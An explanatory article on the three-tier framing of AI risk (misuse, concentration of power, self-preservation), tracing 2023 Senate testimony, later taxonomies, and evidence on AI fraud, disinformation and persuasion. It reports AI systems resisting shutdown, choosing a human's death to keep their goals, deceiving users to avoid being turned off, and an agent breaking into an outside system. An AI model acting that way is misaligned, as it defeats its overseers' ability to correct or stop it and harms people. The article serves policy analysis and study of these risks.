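# Three tiers of AI risk in public policy: misuse, concentration of power, and self-preserving systems

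## The three kinds of risk and where the division comes from

People who advise governments on artificial intelligence (AI) often sort its dangers into three tiers. The first is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. The second is concentration of power, in which a small number of people or institutions gain control over AI and what it makes possible, by lawful or unlawful means. The third is self-preservation, in which an AI system acts to keep itself running when people want to stop or change it.

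The three tiers are a convention of public debate, and no law or technical standard appears to define them. The risk classes in the European Union's AI Act differ because they group uses of AI. Two witnesses at a United States Senate hearing in July 2023 gave early versions of the division, but neither proposed the form now common.

### A case from each tier

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the July 2023 hearing, said that a group had adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion specifically to make sexual material without the consent of the people shown (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). This is an example of the first tier, misuse, because the harm came from software doing what its users wanted. The group needed nobody's permission because Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters and run them.

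Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the same hearing an example that fits the second tier. He had been on a panel in Tianjin at an event for China's top 50 AI start-ups, and he thought state security was the main customer of about 40 of them. Their strengths were recognising faces, voices and the way people walk. This is his own estimate, and it doesn't cover how the state uses the tools. If a state uses them to keep control without legitimate consent or effective checks, that is seizure of power, a narrower and more serious term than concentration of power.

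The example for the third tier comes from laboratory experiments. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, described them in a *Wall Street Journal* interview that Futurism's *Final Destination* quotes. In some recent experiments, an AI system had to either give up its own preservation, by which he meant the goals it had received, or do something that would kill a person. Such systems, he said, "might choose the death of the human". The result is evidence about what a system can do when it has no milder option, but it is little evidence of how often anything similar would happen in ordinary use.

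### The basic terms

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the label keeps moving to newer ones. An AI agent takes many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a terminal.

In July 2023 agents were still a novelty. That month Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a business conference that models with agency "don't just output text, but they can do things", whether with a robot or on the internet (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*). Two weeks later he told the senators about AutoGPT, software that used ordinary chatbots as agents. According to Hendrix's transcript, he said it was not particularly effective yet but might be "a taste of the future".

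Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developer or user intended. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, an essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, compared it to a problem with contracts. Party A relies on party B to achieve an objective, but A cannot write down everything it expects of B because there are too many possible circumstances. A competent B can then follow the letter of the agreement and still defeat its purpose. If A is a person and B is an AI system, the misalignment is the gap between what the person meant and what the system optimises. Misalignment does not require malice or even much intelligence. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, counted as misalignment a vision system that is markedly worse at recognising Black people's faces.

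Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The third tier covers cases where the system has a self-preservation goal, meaning it aims to keep operating and to avoid being switched off or altered. People could also lose control even if no system had such a goal. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, described organisations that hand decisions to AI systems because the systems are faster and cheaper and because competitors do the same. Checking those decisions takes money and effort, so human oversight declines.

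### Two lists at one hearing

Bengio, Amodei and Russell testified on 25 July 2023 before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In his written testimony, Bengio set out three scenarios that particularly worried him.

In the first scenario, somebody intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm. Bengio's example was a system trained on molecular biology data, which can help design medicines but also chemical or biological weapons. He conceded that people could do such things before AI, but said that many more people now could, including non-experts. In the second scenario, an AI tool causes harm that nobody intended. His examples were a loan algorithm biased against people of colour and, much worse, a subtly misaligned military system whose recommendation an operator follows in a nuclear crisis. The third scenario is loss of control, when an AI has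 a goal that "includes or implies maintenance of its own agency", which Bengio equated with a survival objective. A person might give the AI that goal deliberately, or it might arise as a means to some other goal, because a system that is switched off cannot finish its task.

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) grouped AI risks by how soon they might arise. The short-term risks came from systems already in use or about to be: privacy, copyright, bias, factual errors, misinformation and propaganda. The medium-term risk was that in two to three years, AI systems might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse them for large-scale destruction, particularly in biology. The long-term risks came from increasingly autonomous systems, which people might struggle to control and which at the extreme could threaten humanity as a whole. Under questioning, Amodei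 said truly autonomous models were more than two to three years away, though perhaps not much more.

So Bengio asked whether anyone meant the harm, and Amodei asked when it would arrive. The same danger can land in quite different places:

| Danger | Bengio, July 2023 | Amodei, July 2023 | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loan algorithm is biased | Unintended harm by a tool | Short term | None |
| Somebody runs a disinformation campaign | Intentionally harmful tool | Short term | First |
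| Somebody designs a pathogen with AI help | Intentionally harmful tool | Medium term | First |
| AI shifts the balance of power between nations | Not listed | Medium term | Second |
| A few companies control AI | Not listed | Not listed | Second |
| An AI system resists shutdown | Loss of control | Long term | Third |

The lists are nearly the same on AI systems that resist shutdown, which probably made it easier for people to conflate them later. They differ on misuse. Bengio puts disinformation and an AI-designed pathogen in the same category because somebody intends both. Amodei expected them to arise years apart, and that difference in timing was the point of his testimony. He wanted the senators to concentrate on medium-term risks because of their "alarming combination of imminence and severity", and he thought it might be best to approach the long-term risks indirectly, by dealing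 with nearer ones as practice.

Listing risks by intention does not show which to work on first, as listing them by date does, but a list by date becomes outdated. Amodei told Senator Josh Hawley that he estimated 2025 and 2026 for the biological risks, with perhaps some chance of 2024. Those years have now arrived or passed, so "medium term" has to mean something else, whether or not the forecast was right. His categories were also imprecise from the start. He acknowledged that people could misuse the highly autonomous systems he associated with the long term too, and that effects on employment did not fit neatly into any one category.

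### Where the second tier came from

Bengio mentioned concentration of power in three places in his July testimony but did not give it a scenario of its own. He listed it among the concerns he had worked on in earlier years, said governments should avoid it when restricting access to powerful systems, and raised it in a proposal for licences that would require a substantial share of licence holders to spread the benefits. The last two mentions treat it as a possible side effect of regulation. Amodei gave the subject one sentence, on the balance of power between nations, and omitted it when he summarised his testimony aloud.

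Hawley pressed the risk of concentrated power. He asked the room to imagine AI under the control of "one or two or three corporations that are basically governments under themselves", and called the resulting shift of power away from the people the true nightmare. He then questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, which the press had reported as $300 million for at least 10 per cent of the company. In Hendrix's transcript, Amodei said this sounded broadly correct. During the questions, Bengio said he did not want a single country to hold a superhuman AI, because a democratic country might not stay democratic.

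That autumn, in the *Journal of Democracy* essay, Bengio kept three categories and linked each to a kind of misalignment. When somebody uses AI as a weapon, the operator is at odds with society. When a tool does unintended harm, the operator and the AI are at odds. When people lose control of an AI, it is at odds with both the operator and society. This use of "misalignment" is much broader than usual, since in the first category the AI may do exactly what its user wants. Concentration of power still had no category of its own, although Bengio returned to it throughout the essay. He warned that a few individuals in control of superhuman AIs would hold more power than anyone in history, and that rules confining the most dangerous systems to a few laboratories could help bring this about.

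Concentration of power has no obvious place in a scheme that sorts risks by who intended the harm or what the machine got wrong, which helps explain the omission. A company can gather enormous power with an AI system that works perfectly, serves a lawful owner and harms nobody on purpose.

In his statement for the Senate's AI Insight Forum of 6 December 2023, Bengio changed the arrangement by moving power up into a heading with misuse, disinformation and national security. Under it he put current harms, such as deepfake nude images of teenagers, and future ones, such as an AI able to design a lethal and highly transmissible virus. He then named concentration of power as the risk factor common to these dangers. That is hard to reconcile with his later warning in the same statement that open release of the most capable systems could lead to catastrophic misuse by terrorists, because the problem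 in that case is that too many people have the power.

Bengio discussed loss of control under its own heading and described three routes to it. In the simplest, a person instructs a powerful autonomous AI to make self-preservation its primary goal, so misuse, a first-tier risk, canLead to a third-tier one. Some AI researchers had publicly wished for such systems to replace humanity, and Bengio thought that acting on the wish should be a crime. *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, his blog post from May of that year, had also taken deliberate human action as its simplest case, with one or a few genocidal people who had access to a working recipe. The other two routes were accidental. Developers do not know how to give a system good goals reliably, and a system trained on rewards may come to pursue the reward itself.

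### How the lists ran together

Listeners began to mix the two schemes on the day of the hearing. Blumenthal spoke of a superhuman AI that could, on its own, develop a pandemic virus, decide that Joe Biden should not be the next president, or contaminate Washington's water supply. Bengio and Amodei had mostly discussed these harms as misuse, but an AI that acts on its own belongs to Bengio's third scenario and Amodei's long term. *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump dated the same day, gives biological weapons as the example of Amodei's "longer-term risks to humanity", although he had put them two to three years away. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) correctly places them in the medium term.

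The three tiers in common use seem to combine parts of two lists, Bengio's and Amodei's. The distinction between harm caused by a person and harm caused by the machine comes from Bengio's. The sequence comes from Amodei's, starting with misuse, which already happens, and ending with machines that people can't control. Concentration of power replaces unintended harm by tools. The sequence is the weak part. An AI-assisted pandemic belongs to the first tier, but Amodei was only forecasting one, while Bengio thought that loss of control could emerge "in as little as a few years".

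Both men later revised their lists, and both listed concentration of power separately. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Bengio (2024) named four threats: adversaries who use AI for mass destruction, the manipulation of democratic processes, the power of whoever controls the first superintelligent system, and loss of control to rogue AIs. He separated them because the remedies may differ and a remedy for one threat should not worsen another.

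In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei replaced the dates with types of danger. He asked readers to picture powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and to consider what would worry a national security adviser. The first three concerns on his list are autonomy risks, misuse for destruction and misuse for seizing power. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* picked out the same three. They closely match the three tiers, except that autonomy risks come first. But Amodei treats the seizure of power, whether by a dictator or a rogue company, as one kind of misuse, whereas in December 2023 Bengio had traced misuse back to concentrated power.

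## How a risk is assigned to a tier, and which risks do not fit

Amodei and Bengio can both be right about how misuse and power are related, because each tier uses a different kind of test. Misuse depends on what a person intended, concentration of power on who ends up in control, and self-preservation on how the machine behaves. One event can meet all three tests. A general who orders an AI system to guard his regime, and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, has misused AI, seized power and set up a self-preserving machine. Other risks fit no tier, such as a loan algorithm that turns down the wrong people without anyone noticing.

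### Four questions under one label

People also tend to read more into the labels than these tests cover. If an official calls something a third-tier risk, listeners may assume that a machine causes the harm, that the harm is some way off, that the evidence is thin and that the result would be terrible. But a risk's cause, timing, evidence and severity are separate questions.

Each of the four criteria leaves room for interpretation. "Who" can mean the person who acted last or the company that built the system. "When" can mean the date a capability exists or the date people feel its effects. Evidence ranges from recorded cases and laboratory tests to forecasts and argument alone. On "how bad", *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) calls an event catastrophic if it devastates vast numbers of people, but sets no figure. It reserves "existential" for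 catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, which include a permanent dystopia as well as extinction.

Here are seven cases, placed roughly on the four questions:

| Case | Who causes the harm | When | How good the evidence is | How bad it could be | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster clones a relative's voice to ask for money | The fraudster | Now | Recorded cases | Limited for each victim, large in total | Misuse |
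| A state runs an influence campaign with AI-written text | A government | Now | Good on the activity, poor on its effect | Anything from nothing to a swung election | Misuse or concentration of power |
| A novice seeks a biological weapon | The novice | Disputed | Tests and forecasts | Mass death | Misuse |
| A leader commands AI-run security forces | The leader | Later, though surveillance tools exist now | Mostly argument | One country, perhaps for decades | Concentration of power or misuse |
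| One developer dominates the market | Possibly nobody in particular | Partly now | Good on market share, poor on political effects | Depends on what the developer does | Concentration of power |
| An agent follows an instruction to keep itself running | The person who gave the instruction, and the agent | Now, in tests | Laboratory tests | Slight today, loss of control if the agent is far more capable | Self-preservation or misuse |
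| An agent breaks into an outside system to finish its task | The agent, and whoever set it up | Now | Incidents in 2026 | A security breach today, more with more capable agents | Self-preservation on a loose reading, otherwise none |

The voice-clone scam and the biological weapon are in the same tier and have the same answer to "who", but they differ on everything else. People often say that misuse is already happening, which is true of the scam but tells us very little about the weapon. The weapon risk depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with other available means, and this has to be measured separately. The two agent cases more or less belong to the tier that people think of as remote, yet agents already do both things, and the uncertainty is about how much harm they could cause.

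An influence campaign can fall under misuse alone or under concentration of power as well, depending on its target. A government that uses AI propaganda on a foreign electorate is misusing AI. If it uses the same tools on its own citizens to stay in office, it may also be seizing power. Hendrycks and colleagues put propaganda, censorship and surveillance under malicious use, where they also warn that censorship and mass surveillance could concentrate power irreversibly.

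The choice of tier changes the remedy for the leader with AI-run security forces. The standard defence against misuse is to keep tools away from people who would do harm with them, but the leader of a country is an authorised customer and may own the tools. A court, a legislature or an army that can refuse him would restrain him, and policies on access to models do not usually cover those institutions.

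An agent that someone has told to keep itself running fits both the misuse tier, because of the person's instruction, and the self-preservation tier, because of the agent's behavior. Hendrycks and colleagues classify by the person's action, listing the deliberate release of uncontrolled agents as malicious use. Against malicious use in general, they propose better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, and legal liability for developers. Restricted access might well stop someone from giving the instruction. It would do much less about an agent that keeps itself running, without being told to, because this helps with its task. Staying on is then an instrumental goal, meaning one pursued because it helps achieve another goal.

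The break-in fits the tiers worst. The agent took a forbidden route to a goal that somebody had assigned, which is misalignment, and if people could not stop it, there was also loss of control. It wasn't misuse, because nobody wanted it, and it may not have been self-preservation in the strict sense, because the agent may not have had survival as a goal. An official who reads the third tier literally and checks whether a system has that goal could miss this case.

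### What other classifications separate

Before the three tiers became common, people mostly divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the system or the system that misbehaved. Their example was an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

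Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this kind of cause structural. By their test, a risk is structural if changing any one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. By contrast, people worried about misuse ask how to change a malicious person's motives or access, and people worried about accidents ask how to make an engineer more careful or competent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe applied this to nuclear deterrence. If AI helps a state find its rival's hidden missiles and submarines, the rival has a reason to strike early in a crisis, and a war could follow in which no AI system malfunctions or even takes part.

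Zwetsloot and Dafoe also list monopoly as a structural effect, because AI favors big companies if it brings increasing returns to scale. This describes the dominant developer in the table better than most discussion of the second tier does, because it doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions. It also leads to a different policy. They wanted social scientists and historians to join the engineers and biosecurity experts, and they wanted shared norms and institutions, since a company or country that resists competitive pressure alone mostly loses. But structure is hard to use as a separate category, since the Uber crash was an accident with a structural cause and much misuse will have one too. They call structure a perspective, which seems right, but policymakers can't divide a budget by perspective.

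Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, tried to build categories that cover every risk. (This is the same Stuart Russell who testified in 2023.) They borrowed the fault tree from safety engineering, in which an engineer starts with the failure to avoid and repeatedly splits it by yes-or-no conditions. If every split is exhaustive, so is the final list. Their splits are based on accountability, meaning whose actions led to the risk, whether those people acted as one, and whether they acted deliberately. They concede that an exhaustive list is easy to make, since even sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would cover all of them without teaching us anything.

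Critch and Russell's tree has six types of risk, one of which covers harm for which no single institution is mainly responsible. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took over $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, until people stepped in and reversed the damage. Such harm fits none of the three tiers. Self-preservation is only one entry under AI whose effects are worse than its makers expected, alongside deceiving the user and a kind of racketeering, in which a system creates problems that only it can solve. Critch and Russell note that a system has an incentive to stop its user from turning it off, and might use deception or racketeering to do so. On this view, the third tier is a special case of a product that optimizes its own measure of success instead of serving its user.

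Another of their types is wilful indifference, where the makers don't care about the consequences or find their current course too profitable to change. Neither the three tiers nor the older split into accidents and misuse covers this. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader took the post to mean that most of the risk might come from negligent but unintended disasters, which the reader placed between the two categories. Another reader, Rohin Shah, replied that calling something an accident doesn't absolve anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought the word "structural" did suggest that nobody in particular was at fault. The distinction matters for law because a court can hold a negligent company liable but can do little about a structural cause.

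Hendrycks and colleagues sort risks by source into malicious use, an AI race, organisational failure and rogue AIs. The AI race covers competition that pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them. For this they suggest safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. For organisational failure, which they illustrate with Chernobyl and the *Challenger* shuttle, they suggest audits, several layers of defence and strong information security. For rogue AIs they mainly suggest research, because the problem is more technical than the others. This is the most practical of the schemes because it proposes measures for each source. But concentration of power has no category of its own here either. They treat it as part of malicious use, so a company that came to dominate lawfully would be hard to place.

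*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 documents and codes them by entity (whether a human or an AI system caused the risk), intent and timing. It attributes 42 per cent of the risks to AI systems and 37 or 38 per cent to people, as the paper gives both figures. The rest were unclear or attributed to people and AI systems together. Intentional and unintentional harms each made up 35 per cent. These percentages show how often the documents list each kind of risk. They do not measure likelihood or severity, which Slattery and colleagues acknowledge they did not capture.

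So the repository answers only one of the four questions, "who". It does not record evidence or severity, and its "timing" category records whether a harm arises before or after a company deploys a system, without giving a date. The repository suggests that regulators could meet the human-caused risks with training requirements and the AI-caused ones with technical standards. That is optimistic for a case like the instructed agent, where both the human and the AI cause the harm, and the repository acknowledges that its coding simplifies such interactions. Its developers have also not formally tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way.

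Their second classification divides risks by type of harm into 24 subdomains. By a rough count, the three tiers cover six of them: the three kinds of malicious use, the centralisation of power, AI that pursues its own goals, and AI with dangerous capabilities. The average framework in the collection covered eight.

### Whether to sort by date

The tiers' sequence raises an older dispute among researchers over "near-term" and "long-term" AI risk. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that the two terms conflate four things that vary independently. The first is capabilities, or whether an issue comes from today's systems or much more advanced ones. The second is impacts, or whether society feels the effects at once or much later. The other two, certainty and extremity, correspond to the questions of evidence and severity above.

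They found the confusion within individual definitions. One author defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wanted to bridge the two camps, separated immediate from longer-term challenges by how much is known about them as well as by time, describing the first as having "fairly clear players and parameters" and the second as "less certain".

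Prunkl and Whittlestone thought this confusion led people to overlook questions that fall between the clusters, especially about the long-term effects of present-day systems. An algorithm in use now might entrench an inequality for generations, but a reader who classes the algorithm as a "near-term" issue will not think to ask about that. They thought the confusion also made people talk past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with survey data showing that experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone judged that the real disagreement was over how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now.

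The case for sorting risks by date is that a legislative committee gets through only a few bills a year, even if researchers can study ten risks at once. In June 2026 Amodei was still ordering risks by when they might arrive. He wrote that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had upset cybersecurity around the world, that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI autonomy might not be far behind. He called the policy apparatus that has to respond "slow and rickety". He had given another reason to consider timing in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he argued that binding rules can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks and may be right. He therefore wanted limited rules for now, and much stronger ones only on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

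This reply is fair up to a point, because imminence does affect what a government may reasonably force people to do, and Prunkl and Whittlestone were writing about research, where different problems can be studied at the same time. But governments should set priorities by how long each remedy takes rather than by when the harm is expected. A company can change a model's safeguards fairly quickly, while an international agreement needs a shared definition of the problem, a way to monitor compliance and a credible punishment for violations. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made this point in 2019, when they urged governments to start on such institutions during a period of relative calm. Work on a later danger may therefore need to start before work on an earlier one. Amodei's sequence of cyber, biological and autonomy risks also leaves out concentration of power, which tends to build up over time rather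 than arrive on a particular date.

### Bias, jobs and accidents

Biased systems are the clearest example of a risk that the three tiers omit. They can cause harm without anyone intending it, without giving anyone much power, and without the system trying to preserve itself. The evidence for this harm is better than for most risks in the tiers, and researchers have for years treated algorithmic bias as a fairly well-understood problem. It is usually left out because of its scale, but Critch and Russell count harms to individuals as societal once they are widespread enough. In their fictional example, employers use a free algorithm to predict whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm, notice the unemployed and arrest more of them, and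 these arrests reinforce the algorithm's predictions.

Job loss does not fit any of the three tiers, and a summary limited to them leaves it out. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* imagines a country of geniuses and lists five dangers it could pose, three of which match the tiers. The fourth is economic disruption, in which the country threatens nobody and trades peacefully, but is so productive that it causes mass unemployment or "radically" concentrates wealth. The fifth is indirect effects, in which the world changes so fast that some of the changes destabilise it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put jobs first in its list of his warnings, quoting his forecast that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* left jobs out and listed only dangers that match the three tiers, namely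 AI seizing power, autocrats using it for repression and individuals making biological weapons.

The omission also weakens the second tier. Amodei distinguishes a dictator or rogue company seizing power from an economy that concentrates wealth without any wrongdoing, but the tiers put both under concentration of power. People who hear that phrase will mostly think of the dictator. But if AI lets owners replace workers with machines, ordinary, lawful hiring decisions shift wealth and bargaining power to the owners, and unemployment and concentrated power become parts of the same change. Tax and competition policy would be the obvious tools for dealing with it, but they seldom come up in discussions about coups.

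Unlike the older schemes, this one has no firm place for accidents. In *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Arnold and Toner (2021) warned that machine learning is fragile and can fail unpredictably, and that failures would do more harm as it became part of cars, power plants, hospitals and weapons. A hospital system that gives a wrong dose has no goal of its own to defend, so the error does not fit the tier for self-preserving systems. If officials think of machine-caused harm only as machines resisting control, they may overlook unreliable systems, which call for testing, maintenance and incident reports.

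### Gradual disempowerment

Of the risks that do not fit the three tiers, the hardest to dismiss is a loss of control that nobody causes. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over decisions to AI systems step by step until they no longer have much say. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh writes of accumulative risk, where harm builds up over time instead of happening all at once. Bengio had described the mechanism in 2023, when he told the Senate that competition pushes organisations to delegate to faster and cheaper systems.

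Critch and Russell had already worked through a version of it, in a story they call the production web. Competing firms sell software that helps managers run a company, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their job. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind because they can't match the automated ones on price or speed. Life gets better at this stage, with cheap goods and generous severance pay for many of the people who lose their jobs. Automated companies then prefer to deal with each other, since a human counterpart slows them down, and eventually a group of them in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can supply all of one another's needs. These companies then have no commercial reason to look after people. They use up farmland and drinking water, and by the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on them so heavily that switching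 them off would cause economic dislocation and possibly famine.

The story meets none of the tests for a tier, yet it still ends in loss of control. It involves no misuser and no AI that wants to survive, and power does not concentrate among a few people because humans lose it altogether. In the table, the entry under "who" would be "nobody" and the entry under "when" would be "gradually". The worst outcome is as bad as any in the third tier.

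The evidence is the weak part, because Critch and Russell offer a story supported by analogies of limited use. They correctly point out that oil companies have been hard to regulate, but a large part of the reason is that people own those companies and profit from them. The doubtful step is where the companies form a closed loop, since real companies have shareholders and operate in countries whose governments can cut off the electricity. The reply is that a government which depends on the companies for food and water will not cut it off. The outcome then depends largely on whether dependence grows faster than people's ability to manage without the systems. Critch and Russell do ask for an institution that would keep checking whether humanity can still shut down or redirect the automated economy. Parts of that check could be ordinary exercises, such as a port or a hospital trying to run for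 a day without its AI systems to see what stops.

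## Misuse by people: fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons

Misuse involves someone who intends harm, so cases are easier to find than a risk that builds up with nobody in charge. Investigators have found many, which is why officials tend to call misuse a present risk. "Present" can mean that people already use AI while doing harm, or that they do more harm because of it. Only a measure of uplift, meaning how much AI adds to what people could do without it, can show the latter, and most figures in circulation do not include one.

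### Fraud

AI mainly makes impersonation easier. Criminals use it to produce fake social media profiles, identity documents, cloned voices and videos of public figures or relatives, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), a local news report on figures from the US Federal Bureau of Investigation. A familiar example is the phone call from a supposed relative in distress, which AARP, the American association for older people, lists among AI scams. Callers used to rely on a bad line and a frightened listener, but they can now imitate the relative's voice.

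The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center included a section on AI for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million. Across all online crime that year, it received more than a million complaints, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). Complaints that referred to AI therefore made up about 2 per cent of all complaints and about 4 per cent of the losses.

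The average AI complaint involved about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of scam rather than from AI making swindlers more effective. Investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI, accounted for $632 million of the $893 million in AI-linked losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* put the losses from all investment scams at $8.6 billion, so the confirmed AI share of those losses was only about 7 per cent. All other AI-linked scams, including those that impersonate relatives, accounted for about $261 million. Older adults bore $352 million of the AI-linked losses, or nearly two-fifths, according to AARP.

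The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low. Victims can report a cloned voice only if they realise it was cloned, which is less likely when the clone is good. SecureWorld calls the total "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably right for losses in which criminals used AI, but not necessarily for losses that AI caused. Some of these victims would have lost money to the same gang even if it had used only stolen photographs and a script, and some complaints may mention AI only because the fake investment was in an AI company.

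The figures cannot show growth either, because there is no earlier count to compare them with. Measuring uplift would require knowing what a gang earned per victim before and after it adopted the tools, which gangs do not disclose. Still, fraud is more clearly a present harm than the other kinds of misuse, because it has identifiable victims with recorded financial losses.

### Disinformation

To affect an election, a false story has to be written, reach people, change their minds and then change how they vote. The evidence differs so much between these steps that a single verdict on "AI disinformation" is not very useful.

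Disinformation now takes less labour to produce. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a single person in Bangladesh used 29 accounts and a custom program to generate at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories in favour of the Awami League, which had lost power in 2024. A separate script queued videos on YouTube. A technology company in Istanbul sold a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, which ran about a thousand fake accounts and used census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Anthropic's investigators thought some of the operations would otherwise have needed an editorial team or a fully staffed office. They did not test this, but it seems plausible.

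Anthropic graded the reach of several operations on the Breakout Scale, which rates influence campaigns by how far they spread. It put the Malaysian platform in Category Two, meaning that its material appeared on several social networks but there was no evidence that real communities took it up. The platform's dashboards recorded millions of views and likes, but those numbers came from the operators' own software, which also let users choose how many artificial views each target should receive. Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi videos one category higher because they appeared on various channels, though it found no evidence of a wider audience beyond those accounts.

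People who already had an audience did better. Four people with links to Russian state media used Claude as a kind of sub-editor, and their text appeared in established outlets such as Sputnik and RIA Novosti. One of them, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, also spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025. The published items that Anthropic could match to Claude's text ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that was broadcast. The company could not tell what share of the outlets' output involved Claude, and it knows only about campaigns that use its own models and that it detects.

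The evidence on persuasion is much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. Software randomly assigned them to a human or a leading AI model without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuasive effect is the shift in opinion relative to that group.

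Hackenburg and colleagues gave the human persuaders a lot of help. They held a tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited about the top tenth to compete against the AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics and paid them to prepare for about eight hours. The best persuader in each expert group won £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations on the job.

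| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

During eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but the gain in persuasiveness was about one point and could have been chance.

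Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies did close the gap. Its replies had averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted the size of the persuasive effect very well. Accuracy seemed to matter little. False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and participants who heard more of them were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied. This may be the paper's most useful result for a propagandist, because inventing claims is easier than finding true ones.

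In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had spent seven years raising funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence, more than three times as much.

Neither result measures an effect on an election. The participants had agreed to the conversation and were paid for it, while a campaign has to win people's attention first. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure to political messages varies far more than the persuasiveness of each message, so a mediocre argument that reaches millions may have more effect than a brilliant one that reaches a few thousand. In a real election, the other side would also argue its case, possibly with the same model.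 The topics were policies, not candidates, and £1 is a low stake.

A shift in opinion may not change a vote, since somebody who moves from 20 to 33 on a 100-point scale still disagrees. Of the participants who began opposed, 48 per cent ended up in favour after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different human groups. But most of the shift wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, and the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A conversation on the eve of polling day could therefore affect the vote much more than the same conversation months earlier,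 unless repeated conversations sustain the effect, which these experiments did not test.

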